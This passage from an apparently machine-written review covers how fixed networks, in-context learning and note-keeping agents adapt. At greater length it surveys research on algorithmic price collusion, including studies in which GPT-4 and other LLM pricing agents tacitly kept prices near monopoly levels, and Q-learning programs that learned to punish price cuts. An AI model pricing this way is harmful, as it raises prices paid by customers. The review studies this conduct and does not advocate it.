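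The training algorithm rewards the network for its total over all the episodes of a problem. Since different problems call for different actions, the network can score well only by identifying which problem it faces and acting accordingly. After training, the weights can stay fixed while the hidden state adapts to each new problem. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. For example, a network that sets toaster prices could be trained in thousands of simulated markets, each with different buyers. In a new market, it might try prices of 6 and 9 a few times and settle on whichever earned more, without being retrained.

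Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options without knowing how often each one gives a reward. With 10 options and 100 picks, the network collected 83.5 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random picking and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method with strong optimality guarantees. With 50 options and 500 picks, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. But when the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins choices, it did as well as the index. The shortfall therefore came from the slow training, not from a limit on what fixed weights can do.

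Good scores don't show what happens inside the network. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) examined this on 14 small tasks for which the best strategy is known. Ten involved predicting the next observation, and four were bandits with two options. The best strategy for such tasks keeps a summary of past results. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best strategies.

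Mikulik and colleagues then used the computer science concept of simulation to compare the internal workings of the trained networks and the best strategies. One machine *simulates* another if there is a consistent way to translate the second machine's states into the first's, so that the translated states follow one another correctly and produce the same outputs. The researchers trained separate small networks to translate in both directions. The best strategies simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks did not always simulate the best strategies accurately.

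Their explanation is that the networks store more information than the task requires. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both give two heads and one tail, but they may leave a network in two different states, and a single count cannot be translated into both. The match in outputs is also stronger evidence than the match in states, since even untrained networks often scored well on states, probably because their hidden states also keep a record of everything they have received.

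Mikulik and colleagues note that, once its weights are fixed, the network is a state machine that can also be seen as an online learning algorithm. In this case engineers have built a fixed rule that learns, whereas the augmented-state construction redescribes a learner as a fixed rule.

How such a network learns depends on its training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to risk and to situations they have little information about. A toaster network trained only against steady rivals would probably give too much weight to old sales when facing a rival that was also learning. Mikulik and colleagues drew their evidence from tasks with known solutions, and they caution that training may not reach the best strategy in more complex tasks.

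### Learning from a prompt

A large language model has no hidden state of this kind, but it can read a long text, its *context*, before it answers. If the context contains a few solved examples of a new task, the model often solves the next one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this *in-context learning* does not change the model's parameters. Nothing carries over to the next call unless someone puts the earlier results into the next prompt, so the survey suggests that in-context learning suffers from "long-term memory loss".

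Some researchers think the model runs a learning algorithm as it reads. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) states one version of this claim in its title. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. Its *attention* layers compare the current item with earlier ones and combine them according to how well they match.

A small example shows how attention could do the work of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt records that a price cut of 1 sold 2 extra toasters and a cut of 2 sold 4 extra, and then asks about a cut of 3. A learning program could fit the rule "extra sales = w × cut". Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

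w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

and so predicts 3 extra sales. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without storing w. It multiplies each recorded result by the match between the old cut and the new one, here their product, and adds up the results:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

A second layer can do the same with the sales that the first left unexplained. That brings the prediction to 4.5, the same value a second step of gradient descent would give, and further layers would approach the right answer of 6.

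*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block gives the same output with a context as it would without the context if the weights of one of its layers were slightly different. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and the context raises that input from 3 to 4.5. The output is 9, which a weight of 3 would have produced from the original input.

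This argument for learning is weaker than it may seem. The same arithmetic works whenever an input changes, so one could equally describe a warmer room as a change to a thermostat's weights. The substitute weight also depends on the question. If a second question produces an input of 1 without the context and 1.2 with it, the substitute weight is 2.4 instead of 3, so the model has not learned one new weight that applies to every question.

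Some evidence also suggests that in-context learning is not learning from the examples. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) cites a finding that, on certain text tasks, giving the examples random answers hardly reduced performance. The examples may simply have reminded the model of a task it already knew. The experiment resembles the test with false profit figures, and on those tasks the model responded like the bare rule. The same paper cites other work in which models picked up patterns from unfamiliar domains, so the result probably depends on the task.

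*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises the question of whether the gradient-descent account of in-context learning holds for pretrained models. Even if fixed weights can carry out an algorithm, a commercial model's weights may not do so. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still calls the mechanism an open question.

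### Weights that change during use

Some designs make it hard to say whether experience changes a network's weights or its state. *Fast weights* are weights that a program rewrites while working on a task, leaving the rest of the network fixed. In *test-time training*, a model takes training steps on the input it is processing. In both designs, the updated weights act on inputs as ordinary weights do, but they can change as quickly as a hidden state.

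*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes TMEM, a system that stores the events of an episode in fast weights. The researchers gave TMEM and other memory methods additional reinforcement learning, then tested them on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. TMEM's F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the correct ones, rose by 5.12 points, while the other methods' scores rose by 2.62 and 2.79. These gains measure the benefit of the additional training and don't by themselves show that memory in weights is better than memory in text.

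In the Google paper *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues argue that weights and context are both memories that differ in how often they update. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new piece of text, while the blocks that hold long-term knowledge do not change after training. Behrouz and colleagues describe pre-training as a form of in-context learning in which the context is the whole training set.

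"Nested Learning" compares a deployed language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. Its proposed design, Hope, adds blocks that update at several rates between those of the frozen weights and the constantly changing context. The fast blocks adapt quickly and forget soon, while the slow ones retain more. Åström's division into parameters and states relies on a gap between slow and fast quantities, which Hope is designed to fill.

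Other systems change their main weights without a human trainer. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), agents for robots try out edits to their own weights at night. A model with 4 billion parameters ran 15 paired tests of an edit and withdrew it after 14 went clearly against it. A model with 27 billion parameters kept one edit and completed more unfamiliar tasks the next day. This agent is a learner by both the ordinary definition and the feedback criterion, because it changes its parameters based on its own results.

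### Agents that keep notes

An easier way to help the model remember new experience is to let it write things down. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a memory m that an update rule revises after new experience, while the model's parameters stay the same. The rule has the same form as the update U that turns a learner's old parameters into new ones, but m is usually text, and a language model often revises it.

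*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines an agent that works through a series of tasks and receives a score between 0 and 1 after each. A separate module then adds to the agent's memory, using the record of the task and, optionally, the score. Whether the module uses the score matters for the feedback criterion. A toaster agent that noted only its rival's prices would resemble the moving average, while one that noted which prices had earned more would be using its own results.

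*Live-Evo* (2026) compares an agent's performance with and without advice drawn from stored experiences. The program then gives those experiences more weight in later searches if the advice helped and less if it did harm. It also tests each candidate entry by repeating the task, and stores the entry only if it brings a statistically significant improvement. The language model's weights are frozen, but the search weights are stored numbers that the program adjusts according to how much the experiences have helped, much like the cells of a Q-table.

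Notes can also make an agent worse. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that written lessons often help on similar tasks but do harm where they don't apply, and that broad lessons do more harm than specific ones. Errors can accumulate as an agent keeps adding lessons. An agent selling toasters that wrote "higher prices earn more" in December might keep overcharging in January. Many of the harmful lessons became useful again once the researchers limited them to narrower situations.

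*ENGRAM* (2026) distinguishes agents that improve through external memory from those that update their weights. That distinction may not last, because the paper also proposes a way to move verified experience from external memory into the weights.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested frozen models in a market where two sellers of slightly different products each left their pricing to GPT-4 for 300 periods. Each unit cost the seller 1. If the sellers competed for only one period, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. The models were not given either of these prices.

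The model keeps no memory between calls, so a program assembles a new prompt every period. The prompt contains the cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and the seller's own sales and profits. It also includes two files the model wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. The model explains its reasoning, rewrites both files and sets a price. The two models can communicate only through their prices.

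Fish and colleagues used two sets of instructions, both of which told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more. Neither suggested collusion or warned against price wars. In 21 runs with each set, both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 periods under the second set and were higher under the first, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. When the researchers repeated the first version with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79.

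They tested the role of the notes in two ways. In the first experiment, GPT-4 was the only seller, and its prices settled at the monopoly level in all 12 runs. When the program erased both files after every period, prices settled there in only 6 of 12 runs. They did so in 11 runs when it erased only the plans, and in all 12 when it erased only the insights. The notes helped, although the sales record alone was enough half the time. Because GPT-4 had no competitor, this experiment doesn't show whether notes keep prices high between rivals.

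In the second experiment, which did involve rivals, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced one model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. The model then charged 0.039 more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both effects are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that changing the stored text can change what a frozen model charges.

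It is less clear how much of the high price the models *learned* in the market. Before seeing any sales, models with either set of instructions answered 20 times out of 20 that a firm typically sells more by pricing below a competitor. A Q-learning program starts without such knowledge. Fish and colleagues say it is an open question what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars. If a model already has that tendency when it enters the market, two copies could keep prices high with very little adaptation to each other.

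### The 2026 replications

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first set of instructions again led to higher prices than the second, but prices were lower overall than in the original experiment. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set and 29% with the second. The average price with the second set was below the competitive level.

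*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some differences between sellers can weaken collusion. Two patient language models charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one model pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. With five patient models, the gap was 3%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%.

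*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for the question of learning. It compares two ways of using language models to set prices in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In the first, the model saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. In the second, it saw a summary of its own results and chose a set of probabilities, from which a program drew prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. Buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the first arrangement, and 95% when both used the second.

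In further tests, in a market with differentiated products, most of the difference came from the information the model received. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price increase, as did summarising the history, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect. Bichler and colleagues therefore describe each deployment as an "induced learning rule", which depends on the prompt, the memory and the timing of calls as well as the model. An assessor who examined only the frozen weights would miss most of these factors.

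The researchers also wrote a simple algorithm to imitate the second arrangement. It keeps much of its previous set of probabilities, gives more weight to prices that have recently been profitable, and only occasionally tries higher prices. It reproduced the model's final prices better than any of the alternatives they tested. This is good evidence that a frozen model can behave like a program that learns from its own profits, at least over 2,000 periods. The algorithm does not explain the high prices under the first arrangement, where the models' written reasoning was mostly about the rival.

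### What a reset takes away

One can accept these results and still think a frozen model adapts only in a weaker sense, because clearing its context and notes returns it to exactly its original state. How much a new session erases depends on the system's design.

| Program | What experience changes during use | What survives into a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that reads only the last price | Nothing beyond the last price | Nothing to lose |
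| Frozen network with a hidden state or context | The hidden state or context | Nothing, unless someone saves it |
| Language model with notes | The context and the notes | The notes |
| Network with fast weights | The fast weights | The fast weights, if the designer saves them |
| Q-learning program | The table of estimates | The table |

A reset seems to limit how long learning lasts rather than show that none took place. Suppose the owner of a Q-learning program reset its table of values to the starting values every midnight. By six in the evening the program would have learned a good deal, and hardly anyone would deny this because of the coming reset.

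Another argument against calling a frozen model a learner is that nothing it encounters can change the weights that govern how it uses its context. But ordinary Q-learning also has a fixed rule, its update formula, which it never changes. An analyst can read that formula in one line, while nobody can yet read a large network's weights that way, so the frozen model may be harder to predict.

The limited context has a clearer effect. At one price every two minutes, a record of 100 periods covers 3 hours and 20 minutes, and anything older drops out unless the model has noted it. In the earlier example, an old estimate in the Q-table keeps half its weight after nine days. A language model without notes is therefore closer in speed to the running average than to the Q-table.

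However, a pricing pattern can persist in the market after the events that produced it are no longer in the model's input. If both sellers charge 9 because the last 100 periods show both charging 9, they keep adding 9s to the record. Bichler and colleagues found that shortening the full price history did not lower prices, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Resets make a practical difference to testing. If a model starts every session in the same state and keeps no notes, a test of its first hour remains valid for the first hour of every later session. If it accumulates notes across sessions, the result may no longer hold. Even without notes, a test cannot cover every case. Two sellers with six possible prices each can produce 36^100 different price records over 100 periods, a number with 156 digits.

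It is harder to say whether a context can support learning that accumulates over months. Behdin and colleagues accept that one can in principle treat context as part of a hidden state, and in-context learning as a rule for continual learning. But they consider it an open question whether a limited context lets a deployed agent explore well enough and work out which of its earlier actions led to later rewards. Keeping notes may let the agent do this over a longer period, but written lessons also introduce errors.

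Two sellers may affect each other within an hour. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after failing to sell. From the third period the model matched the rule's price, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. They reached the price ceiling in period 21, which would take 42 minutes at two minutes a period.

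## Does pricing above the competitive level require learning? Models and simulations

Two sellers' pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level even if neither program learns. For example, a *trigger* rule charges the monopoly price if the rival charged it last time, and the competitive price otherwise. Two copies that start at the monopoly price stay there for as long as they run. But somebody had to write that rule, quite possibly to keep prices high. It is harder to say whether prices can rise above the competitive level when nobody intends them to, and what part learning plays when they do. Firms rarely disclose their pricing code, so economists have mostly studied this with mathematical models and simulated markets.

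### Two learners that punish price cuts

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers compete in the same kind of market that Fish and colleagues later used with language models. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Demand follows a *logit* formula, in which buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper product or buying nothing, so the more expensive seller loses some customers but not all.

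Each seller runs a Q-learning program that chooses among 15 prices. The program's table has 225 rows, one for each possible pair of the two sellers' last prices, and its random exploration gradually fades out. A session ends when the best price in every row of both tables has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of the range, a session took 850,000 periods on average.

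Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a share of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average gain was between 70% and 90% throughout.

High prices alone do not establish collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a price cut pays. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning, with an average gain of 85%, and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. Afterwards both programs went back to following their tables. The other program cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the other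 program dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price lost more than it gained. After a small forced cut, both prices fell even further before recovering, which would be unlikely if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

The gain was much smaller for programs with no memory, which could not punish, and for programs that gave little weight to future profit, which had little reason to avoid punishment. Both kinds priced close to the competitive level.

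By the time of the forced cut, the programs had in effect stopped learning. The punishment came from looking up an entry in a table they had learned earlier, and that table alone kept prices high. A programmer could copy its 225 entries into a fixed rule that would punish in the same way.

The tables also depended on the rival each program had learned against. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions and switched off random exploration, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered as the programs updated their tables. This is good evidence that programs trained together had adapted to each other.

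### How the update formula changes the price

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, show that high prices can also come from learning badly. In their basic market, two sellers with a unit cost of 2 offer identical goods, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and nobody will pay more than 10. The pricing programs remember no past prices and give no weight to future profit, so they cannot punish a rival's price cut or be deterred from cutting by the prospect of punishment.

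Asker and colleagues compared two ways a pricing program can update its estimates. In *asynchronous* updating, the usual form of Q-learning, the program revises only its estimate for the price it charged. In *synchronous* updating, it also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and revises all its estimates. Over 100 runs, the median price settled at 8.34 with asynchronous updating, while every run with synchronous updating settled at 2.13, the higher of the two competitive prices, after about 105 periods.

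The asynchronous programs get stuck in the following way:

1. Every estimate starts higher than any profit the seller could make, so each program tries one price after another and marks each down.
2. A program that charges 7.90 while its rival is cheaper sells nothing. If this happens often enough, its estimate for 7.90 becomes very low.
3. Later, both programs happen to charge 8. They split the sale and earn 3 each.
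4. If 3 is more than either program's estimate for any other price, both charge 8 again, and go on doing so.

Charging 7.90 would now earn 5.90. An asynchronous program would have to charge that price to correct its old estimate, while a synchronous program corrects the estimate without doing so.

Giving the programs a little economic knowledge removes most of the effect. When Asker and colleagues built in only the assumption that a higher price never increases sales, final prices fell to between 2.03 and 3.84. Adding random exploration to the asynchronous programs lowered prices less, and the median price was still 4.15 with the most exploration they tried.

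*Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues to an earlier version of this work, attributes the difference to how the programs explore. Asker and colleagues' programs explored mechanically because of their high starting estimates, whereas those in the 2020 experiment explored at random. The reply maintains that asynchronous programs with random exploration learn genuinely collusive strategies. The forced price cuts support this for the 2020 programs, but high prices in simulations may also have other causes. When Asker and colleagues gave asynchronous programs a memory but still no concern for the future, the median was 8.75, so much of the increase did not come from punishment.

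Better updating does not always bring prices down to the competitive level either. Among programs with a memory and a high weight on future profit, those that updated synchronously settled at a median price of 6.25, compared with 10 for those that updated asynchronously.

### Fixed rules, commitment and revision

The pricing programs in Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016) do not learn. Each firm commits to a program that runs unchanged in the short run. Over time, a firm may discover what its rival's program does and get a chance to revise its own. Salcedo argues that, within certain parameter ranges, this inevitably leads to collusion.

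A two-day example from Salcedo shows the central step. Two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

1. Seller A installs a program that copies B's price almost at once.
2. B finds out what the program does and gets a chance to revise its own.
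3. If B chooses the low price, A's program copies it and B earns 1 that day. On the second day B earns 1 again, or at most 3 if A has revised its program in the meantime. If µ is the chance that A revises, B expects at most 1 + (1 − µ) + 3µ = 2 + 2µ.
4. If B chooses the high price, it earns 2 on the first day and 2 again on the second unless A revises, in which case B might earn nothing. It therefore expects at least 4 − 2µ.

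The high price is better for B whenever µ is below one half. A can anticipate this, so it has a reason to install the copying program if both are stuck at the low price. The argument works because revision is possible but infrequent, which lets B respond to A's program and rely on A to keep copying it.

Calvano and colleagues object that Salcedo's result requires each firm to be able to decode the other's program while that program stays unchanged, and they call its practical relevance controversial. How much this matters probably depends on the program. A seller could recognise a copying rule after a few price changes, but would need far longer to reconstruct a table with 225 entries. In *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2026) extend their related model from two prices to a larger set.

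*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models a market in which some firms can change prices more often than others. Prices in the model rise above the competitive level without decoding or collusive rules. Hansen, Misra and Pai note that the firms know the true demand, so they have nothing to learn about their customers.

Suppose two toaster sellers each have a cost of 4, and that each sells this many toasters a day:

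14 − 4 × own price + 3 × rival's price

If A and B both set prices once a day at the same moment, the competitive price is 6 and each earns 16. In a second case, B uses a program that responds within minutes to any price A sets by always choosing the price that earns B the most at that moment.

1. A knows that a price cut will win few customers, because B will cut too before many have switched.
2. For the same reason, A loses fewer customers by raising its price, because B's best reply is to go up as well.
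3. A's best price is therefore 6.39 instead of 6, and B's program replies with 6.15.

A now earns 16.4 a day and B earns 18.4. If B's price had stayed at 6, A's increase would have reduced its own profit to 15.4. B's rule contains no threat, and B would follow it even if B cared only about today's sales. The model also explains why firms that change prices more often charge less than otherwise identical rivals. The increase is small in this example, but it requires only a fast, predictable response and a slower seller who takes that response into account.

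### A learner against a rival that never responds

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers almost the opposite case. One seller deploys a learner with a *no-regret* guarantee: in the long run, its average profit is at least what it would have earned by always charging the single price that was best in hindsight. The other seller then chooses a fixed probability for each price and draws a price at random from this distribution in every round, regardless of what the learner does.

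Suppose two sellers offer identical toasters, and each toaster costs its seller 4. Every round, each seller charges a whole number from 5 to 10, and one customer buys the cheaper toaster. If the prices tie, the sellers split the sale. The competitive price is 5 or 6, and at 6 each seller earns an average of 1 a round. Now suppose one seller tosses a coin every round, charging 7 on heads and 10 on tails.

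1. If the learner charges 6, it always sells and earns 2.
2. If it charges 9, it sells only on tails, but earns an average of 2.50, more than at any other price.
3. A no-regret learner therefore ends up charging 9 almost all the time.
4. On heads, the rival undercuts it and earns 3, for an average of 1.50.

Customers pay 8 on average, and both sellers earn more than they would at 6. The rival never reacts, so it cannot be punishing the learner.

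Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of probabilities leads to high prices against any no-regret learner. They can guarantee only small fractions of the monopoly price, but their numerical evidence suggests that about 74% is possible. Their main models assume that customers buy the same total amount at any price, which favours high prices. They also prove that if the learner meets a stricter standard, no *swap* regret, the pair can be in equilibrium, with neither seller able to gain by switching to another algorithm. Under this standard, the seller could not have done better by replacing every instance of one price with another, such as charging 8 each time it charged 9.

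The result casts doubt on the claim that co-adaptation causes the harm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that average prices become competitive when both sellers' algorithms meet the stricter standard. Two sellers that keep learning from each other can therefore produce lower prices than one learner facing a rival that never changes.

However, the learner has to be able to adapt. If it stopped learning and always charged 9, the rival could charge 8 every round and earn 4. If it keeps learning, the rival can do this only until the learner cuts its price to 7. The prospect of that price cut discourages the rival much as a threat would, although nobody wrote a threat into either program.

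### One seller learns and the other follows a rule

Many sellers already use simple repricing rules, so a learner's first competitor may well be a seller that follows one. *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, by Xu, starts with two rule-following sellers and then gives one of them a Q-learning program. The simulated market uses the same form of demand as Calvano and colleagues' simulation. Xu tested four rules for the other seller, with 1,000 runs for each rule.

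| Rule of the other seller | Both prices before | Learner's price after | Rule-follower's price after | Profit gain (learner, rule-follower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply for one period | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 18%, 85% |
| Undercut by one step | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 84%, 115% |
| Trigger | 1.47 or 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 100%, 100% |
| Match the rival up to a ceiling of 1.66 | Any up to 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 61%, 61% |

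Every run ended at the prices shown. Xu also proves that adopting the learner never lowers either price if the rule never charges more than the learner and never responds to a price rise with a cut. The learner must also give enough weight to future profit and settle on a steady price.

The toaster market with gradual demand shows why undercutting can lead to such high prices. Suppose B always charges 0.25 less than A's last price, but never less than 6. Once prices are steady, A's daily profit at a price p is

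(p − 4) × (14 − 4p + 3(p − 0.25)) = (p − 4) × (13.25 − p)

which is highest when p is about 8.63. B then charges 8.38, and the two earn about 21 and 28 a day instead of 16 each. A could earn 33 for one day by cutting to 6.89, but B would follow it down to 6.64. If A then went straight back to 8.63, it would sell nothing the next day, which is why the result requires patience.

A manager who knew B's rule and the demand could do this calculation on paper. Xu similarly argues that the price rises because one seller knows the other's rule, and that any algorithm that can learn that rule would have the same effect. The Q-learning program matters because it can find the high price without being given the rule or the demand.

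The seller that keeps its rule does at least as well as the learner in all four cases. In Xu's simulations, replacing that seller's rule with a second learner raised prices further if the rule was best-reply or ceiling, but lowered them if it was undercutting or trigger.

Wang and colleagues compared a market with two Q-learning sellers to one in which the second seller used an undercutting rule instead. The second seller's average price was 1.79 with Q-learning and 1.87 with the rule, which also raised its profit by about 13%. A fixed rule is easier to learn against than another learner, so the Q-learning program soon learns that the monopoly price is its best choice. When Wang and colleagues forced each seller in turn to cut its price, the learner returned to the monopoly price almost at once whichever seller had cut, which shows that it had learned to cooperate but not to punish price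 cuts.

To find when this advantage holds, Wang and colleagues analysed a simpler market with only two prices, in which the rule copies the learner's last price. Each seller's demand is 1 − own price + b × rival's price, so b measures how much demand a seller gains when its rival raises its price. As before, δ is the weight on future profit.

- A learner and a copying rule both end up at the high price if δ is at least 0.5, and at the low price otherwise.
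- Two learners both end up at the high price if δ is at least the square root of b ÷ (2 − b). They stay at the low price if δ is below b ÷ (2 − b), and alternate between the two prices in the range between.

If b is 0.8, the two thresholds for a pair of learners are about 0.67 and 0.82. At a δ of 0.6, two learners stay at the low price, while a learner and a rule reach the high one. If b is 0.1, two learners reach the high price once δ is 0.23, so at 0.4 they earn more than a learner and a rule would. Wang and colleagues think values of δ below 0.5 are very unlikely in practice, because sellers can change prices so often. Their theorem guarantees that above 0.5, a learner and a rule do at least as well as two learners.

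### Training time and sensitivity to settings

The most obvious objection to the simulations is that the learning takes too long. At one price every two minutes, 850,000 periods would take more than three years, and few firms would let a program experiment on real customers for that long. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but they argue that prices begin to rise well before the programs settle and that firms can train programs in simulated markets before using them. In their test with new partners, the programs settled again in less than a tenth of the original time.

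Asker and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to new partners. They trained pairs of programs in a market where the cost was 2 and the competitive price was at most 2.57. The asynchronous programs charged 9.08 on average with their original partners. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs and stopped all learning, the average over 10,000 periods fell to about 4.7. That was still well above the competitive price, but the excess over that price was about two-thirds smaller than with the original partners. When the newly paired programs could keep learning, the average was 6.3 if demand was the same as in training and about 4.8 if it differed.

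Results can also change with a few settings, including the number of sellers. When Xu reduced δ to 0.5, the learner facing the undercutting rule settled at about 1.70 instead of 1.92. When its random exploration faded ten times as fast, it ended up between 1.77 and 1.81 and sometimes did not settle. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the average profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. In Asker and colleagues' market without memory, the median price was already at the competitive level with four asynchronous sellers.

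*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, doubts that price signals alone are enough for collusion when sellers differ and disagree about the terms. Calvano and colleagues had already tested a version of this by lowering one seller's cost. When its cost was half the other's, the profit gain was still 76%. This suggests unequal costs need not prevent collusion between two similar programs, but it doesn't show what happens when the programs themselves differ. In 2026, Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between programs considerably weakened collusion among language-model sellers.

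Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with DQN and A2C, two more advanced learning methods that use neural networks, which makes the results harder to dismiss as a quirk of Q-learning. Pairs of learners charged an average of 1.68 with DQN and 1.59 with A2C, lower than the 1.79 with Q-learning. But a seller using the undercutting rule charged 1.89 against DQN and 1.84 against A2C, about as much as against Q-learning. High prices therefore seem to depend less on the learning method when a learner faces a rule than when it faces another learner.

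### Which results need a learner

The models differ in how sellers reach a high price and in what stops them from abandoning it. Suppose every program stopped learning once prices were high. If a seller could then profit by cutting its price, the high price had depended on continued learning or on a seller not noticing the opportunity.

| Model | What finds the high price | Would a price cut pay if all programs were frozen? |
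|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Two learners | Hardly ever |
| Asker and colleagues, asynchronous programs without memory | Two learners | Yes, for either seller |
| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | One learner, facing fixed probabilities | Yes, for the seller that never responds |
| Xu; Wang and colleagues, undercutting rule | One learner | Not for a patient learner, but it would for the rule-follower |
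| Salcedo | Firms that revise their programs | Not for a seller facing a copying program |
| Brown and MacKay | A slower seller that anticipates a fast response | No |

Brown and MacKay's result requires only that the fast seller commit to a rule that responds to its rival, and that the slow seller know how the rule will respond. A pair of trigger rules requires even less, provided that both start at the monopoly price.

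In Salcedo's model, firms adapt by revising their pricing programs, which takes the place of learning in other models. Each program can be as simple as copying the last price, but a firm changes its program in response to what the other firm's program does. Anyone testing either program between revisions would find a fixed rule, although on the loop view the two firms are adapting to each other.

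When a learner faces an undercutting rule, learning mainly substitutes for information. The learner can find the high price without knowing the demand or the rule, but a manager who knew both could set the same price by hand. The case that learning is necessary is stronger in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, where the learner's continuing ability to adjust keeps the other seller from undercutting it every round. But only one of the two sellers in that model adapts.

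Calvano and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the danger that writers on adaptive agents describe. Two programs that start with no knowledge of the market develop punishments that fit each other and that nobody designed. Someone could write the same tables by hand, but would have to intend the result. But the programs learn from each other before the test, and they can keep the price high after they stop changing.

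## Who adapts when real sellers use pricing software?

Researchers who simulate a market can read every program in it, but those who study real markets usually have only the prices. Prices seldom show whether a program changed its own response, a manager changed the program's settings, or the supplier released a new version.

### Amazon sellers who raise prices at night

Amazon lists competing offers for the same item on one page and places one seller, usually the cheapest, behind the main purchase button. About 83% of purchases go through that button, so undercutting by a cent can win most of the sales. Many sellers pay a repricing company, whose software receives a notice from Amazon within seconds of a rival's price change and sends back a new price. The seller fills in a short form specifying how far to undercut, the lowest acceptable price, and what to do when undercutting would go below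 it. The program can stop at that minimum or "reset" by jumping back up to a maximum price.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that sellers who began using a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, the competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%.

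The toaster market shows how one seller's reset raises a rival's price. Suppose B follows the bare rule, undercutting by 1 with a price floor of 5. A also undercuts by 1, but raises its price to 10 whenever undercutting would take it below 7.

1. A charges 10 and B answers with 9.
2. A drops to 8 and B to 7.
3. A's next price would be 6, which is below its minimum, so it jumps to 10.
4. B still charges 1 less than A, so it goes up to 9, and the fall starts again.

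The lower of the two prices runs through 9, 8, 7 and 7, an average of 7.75, whereas two rules without a reset would have ended at 5. A loses some sales when it resets, because B is much cheaper until it raises its price too. Sellers can reduce this loss by resetting while shoppers are asleep. In Musolff's data, nearly all the cycles that last a day restart between 1 am and 9 am Chicago time, most of them around 4 am. One repricing company told its customers that a nightly reset could help push up every competitor's price.

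Sellers may choose to reset where competition is already unusual, so a simple comparison of markets could mislead. Musolff avoided this problem by using days when the data supplier's system became overloaded and skipped scheduled resets. The price behind the main button was about 2% higher on days when the reset went ahead than on days when the system skipped it.

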